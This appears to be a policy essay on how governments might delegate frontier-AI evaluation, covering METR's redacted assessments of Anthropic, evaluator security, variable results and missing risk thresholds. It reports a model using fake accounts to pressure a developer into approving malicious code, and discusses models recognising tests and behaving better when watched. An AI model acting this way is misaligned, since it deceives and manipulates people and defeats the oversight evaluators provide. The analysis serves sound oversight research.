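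Buck, a LessWrong writer from the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor turns private facts into a conclusion that others can read. He doesn't mean the term as an accusation. Sometimes this process is the only way to tell the public anything about a secret system, but readers have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as its honesty.

The same report's section on AI research shows how much a public version can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators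 implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it sounds more reassuring than "about two" would have.

### Developers' reasons for confidentiality

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to give assessors only the minimum information they need and to protect trade secrets such as model weights and training data. It also points out that a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone defeat it. Assessors should have to show they can protect secrets before they receive any. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons and names computing power and training as commercially sensitive subjects.

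Evaluators can also be targets of attacks. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A small non-profit that holds secrets from several rival developers will probably attract more attacks like these.

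These are good reasons to keep weights and working attack methods secret. They are weaker reasons to hide how often a monitor fails, because a developer can usually publish a failure rate without describing which behaviour the monitor misses. Commercial secrets are harder to judge. Details of a training method could help rivals build dangerous models sooner, but the developer also profits from keeping them private, so it shouldn't decide alone.

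### Who controls publication

The Forum doesn't say who should make the final decision on what an evaluator publishes. The terms METR has disclosed for several of its assessments differ a good deal. Before the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) wrote a summary that Anthropic could edit. Anthropic had less control over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although it could still remove secrets. The last row of the table gives the terms Anthropic announced on October 15 for METR staff who work inside the company.

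| Assessment or agreement | What METR can see | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report on four developers, early 2026 | Internal models with their written reasoning, and non-public evidence | Each developer approved the release of its non-public evidence but had no editorial control |
| Summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model with its reasoning for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers and a staff interview | Anthropic could review and edit the text; METR approved the final version |
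| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Terms for METR staff inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic has no veto and can redact only within narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it finds a redaction justified |

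Anthropic didn't use its veto or redact anything in the misalignment review. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions. A veto can do harm even when nobody uses it, because an evaluator may soften a draft to get it published. The public also can't tell how many reviews a developer has blocked.

The October terms are much better. They cover categories such as customers' data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR can object publicly if Anthropic applies a category too broadly. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. But Anthropic agreed to these terms voluntarily, and nothing obliges its competitors to offer the same.

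METR's November assessment shows how much a developer can withhold even without a veto. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed the redactions at the top of its report and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell how much is missing but can't check the conclusion.

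An evaluator also has to decide how to rate a developer that withholds information. Buck points out that if the evaluator makes its best guess, a developer with something to hide gains by hiding it, but if the evaluator assumes the worst, the developer can dismiss the rating as uninformed. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, once gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and this made the rating less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. It seems better to publish a best guess and state separately what the developer refused to show, so that customers and regulators can penalise the refusal.

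A government agency could also read the unredacted version and say whether the public version is fair. This would work only if the agency were free to publish its view. CAISSI has stopped publishing its own safety reports, and NIST wants to approve in advance what consortium members say about their joint work.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator who can see and publish everything needs a reliable test. A recognised laboratory can certify an electric heater because the method and pass mark are fixed and the heater works the same way in the laboratory as at home. An AI model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

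In one UK AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found this model the most aggressive of those they tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about why. Better training could explain it, or the newer models might be better at noticing tests, which would make the test less useful.

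A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If a model behaves well in all of n tests, statisticians can usually say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/n of similar cases. Now suppose that the model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests are informative, so the limit rises to

3 / (n(1 − r))

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the rate is 0.3% if the model never recognises a test and 3% if it recognises 90% of them. If it recognises them all, the tests set no limit on the rate. Evaluators rarely know what share of tests a model recognises, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its own report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

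More realistic tests and reading the model's reasoning should both help, but neither is conclusive. Evaluators can also study how models behave in real use, but this requires access to the developer's records, which outside evaluators often don't have.

Models can also mistake a real system for a test. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet.

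### Results that change with tools and effort

The government institutes' joint exercise in 2025 found that small changes in a test's design can significantly affect its result. The Frontier Model Forum reports the same problem with developers' own tests. Minor changes in wording can strongly affect a model's responses, and results vary somewhat even when a test is repeated unchanged. The Forum also says that the lack of technical standards makes evaluators' results hard to compare.

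Evaluators usually find more ability when they put in more effort, so they can't easily tell when they have found a model's limit. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved. METR couldn't set an upper limit from these tasks and said it would need to write more hard ones. It still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

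METR often expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. If a rule had banned models with time horizons above 24 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the ban applied.

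The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4 times. Two honest evaluators with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the pace of progress had barely changed or almost tripled.

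Deep access doesn't remove this uncertainty. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's new arrangement with Anthropic that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

### No agreed level of acceptable risk

Experts can agree on the evidence and still disagree about whether a model has passed. In its August report, Anthropic also rated the risk from AI that automates research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report, so lack of access doesn't explain the disagreement.

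Anthropic had written that threshold itself and changed it before the August report. Such a change can be justified, since a threshold may turn out to be vague or to measure the wrong thing. But a heater manufacturer can't change the maximum safe temperature shortly before a laboratory tests its product.

Words such as "low" and "very low" make the problem worse, because developers haven't agreed on what probabilities they stand for. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. An argument can be inadequate even if its conclusion is right, so a regulator would need to specify how strong the evidence must be as well as how much risk it will accept.

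A government could set provisional thresholds and revise them on a published schedule, rather than leave these choices to private testers. The first thresholds would be crude, but evaluators would at least apply the same ones.

### Which tests are ready to delegate

Buck distinguishes *fact generation*, such as running a test, from *evidence analysis*, working out what all the facts imply about risk. He thinks the two need different skills and that one organisation need not do both. Governments can delegate much fact generation now. Analysis is less ready to be delegated, particularly when a conclusion depends on what a model would do in an untested situation.

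| Kind of test | Ready for routine delegation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a fixed benchmark with specified settings | Yes | Someone else can repeat it and compare the scores |
| Checking whether a developer followed its written safety procedures | Yes | The auditor compares records with a known rule |
| Looking for weaknesses in a developer's computer security | Yes, for finding faults | Specialist firms already do this, but a clean result doesn't prove that the system is secure |
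| Trying to defeat a model's safeguards | Partly | A success proves a weakness, while a failure may reflect the tester's skill |
| Measuring help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Partly | Outside experts can write and run the tests, but the result depends heavily on tools and effort |
| Finding the upper limit of a model's abilities | No | The strongest models can exceed the hardest available tasks |
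| Showing that a model is not misaligned | No | The model may recognise the test, and existing methods may miss the problem |
| Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable | No | There is no agreed threshold, and the public has a stake in the choice |

An accredited laboratory can run the tests marked "yes" if someone rechecks a sample. For those marked "partly", an agency can hire outside specialists, but it should publish the settings and decide for itself what the result means.

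Governments should still bring in outsiders as researchers for the work marked "no". METR's misalignment review was useful because METR could explain why it agreed with Anthropic and what concerns it had. A certificate with only the words "low risk" would have left out both.

Accreditation should also cover how safely an evaluator runs its tests. The same evaluation partner built the tests in all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, and the models were running without the cyber safeguards of the public versions. An AI evaluator can cause harm during the test itself, as well as by approving a dangerous product, as a laboratory that tests heaters badly might. An evaluator should have to show that it can keep a model off the open internet before it receives one without safeguards.
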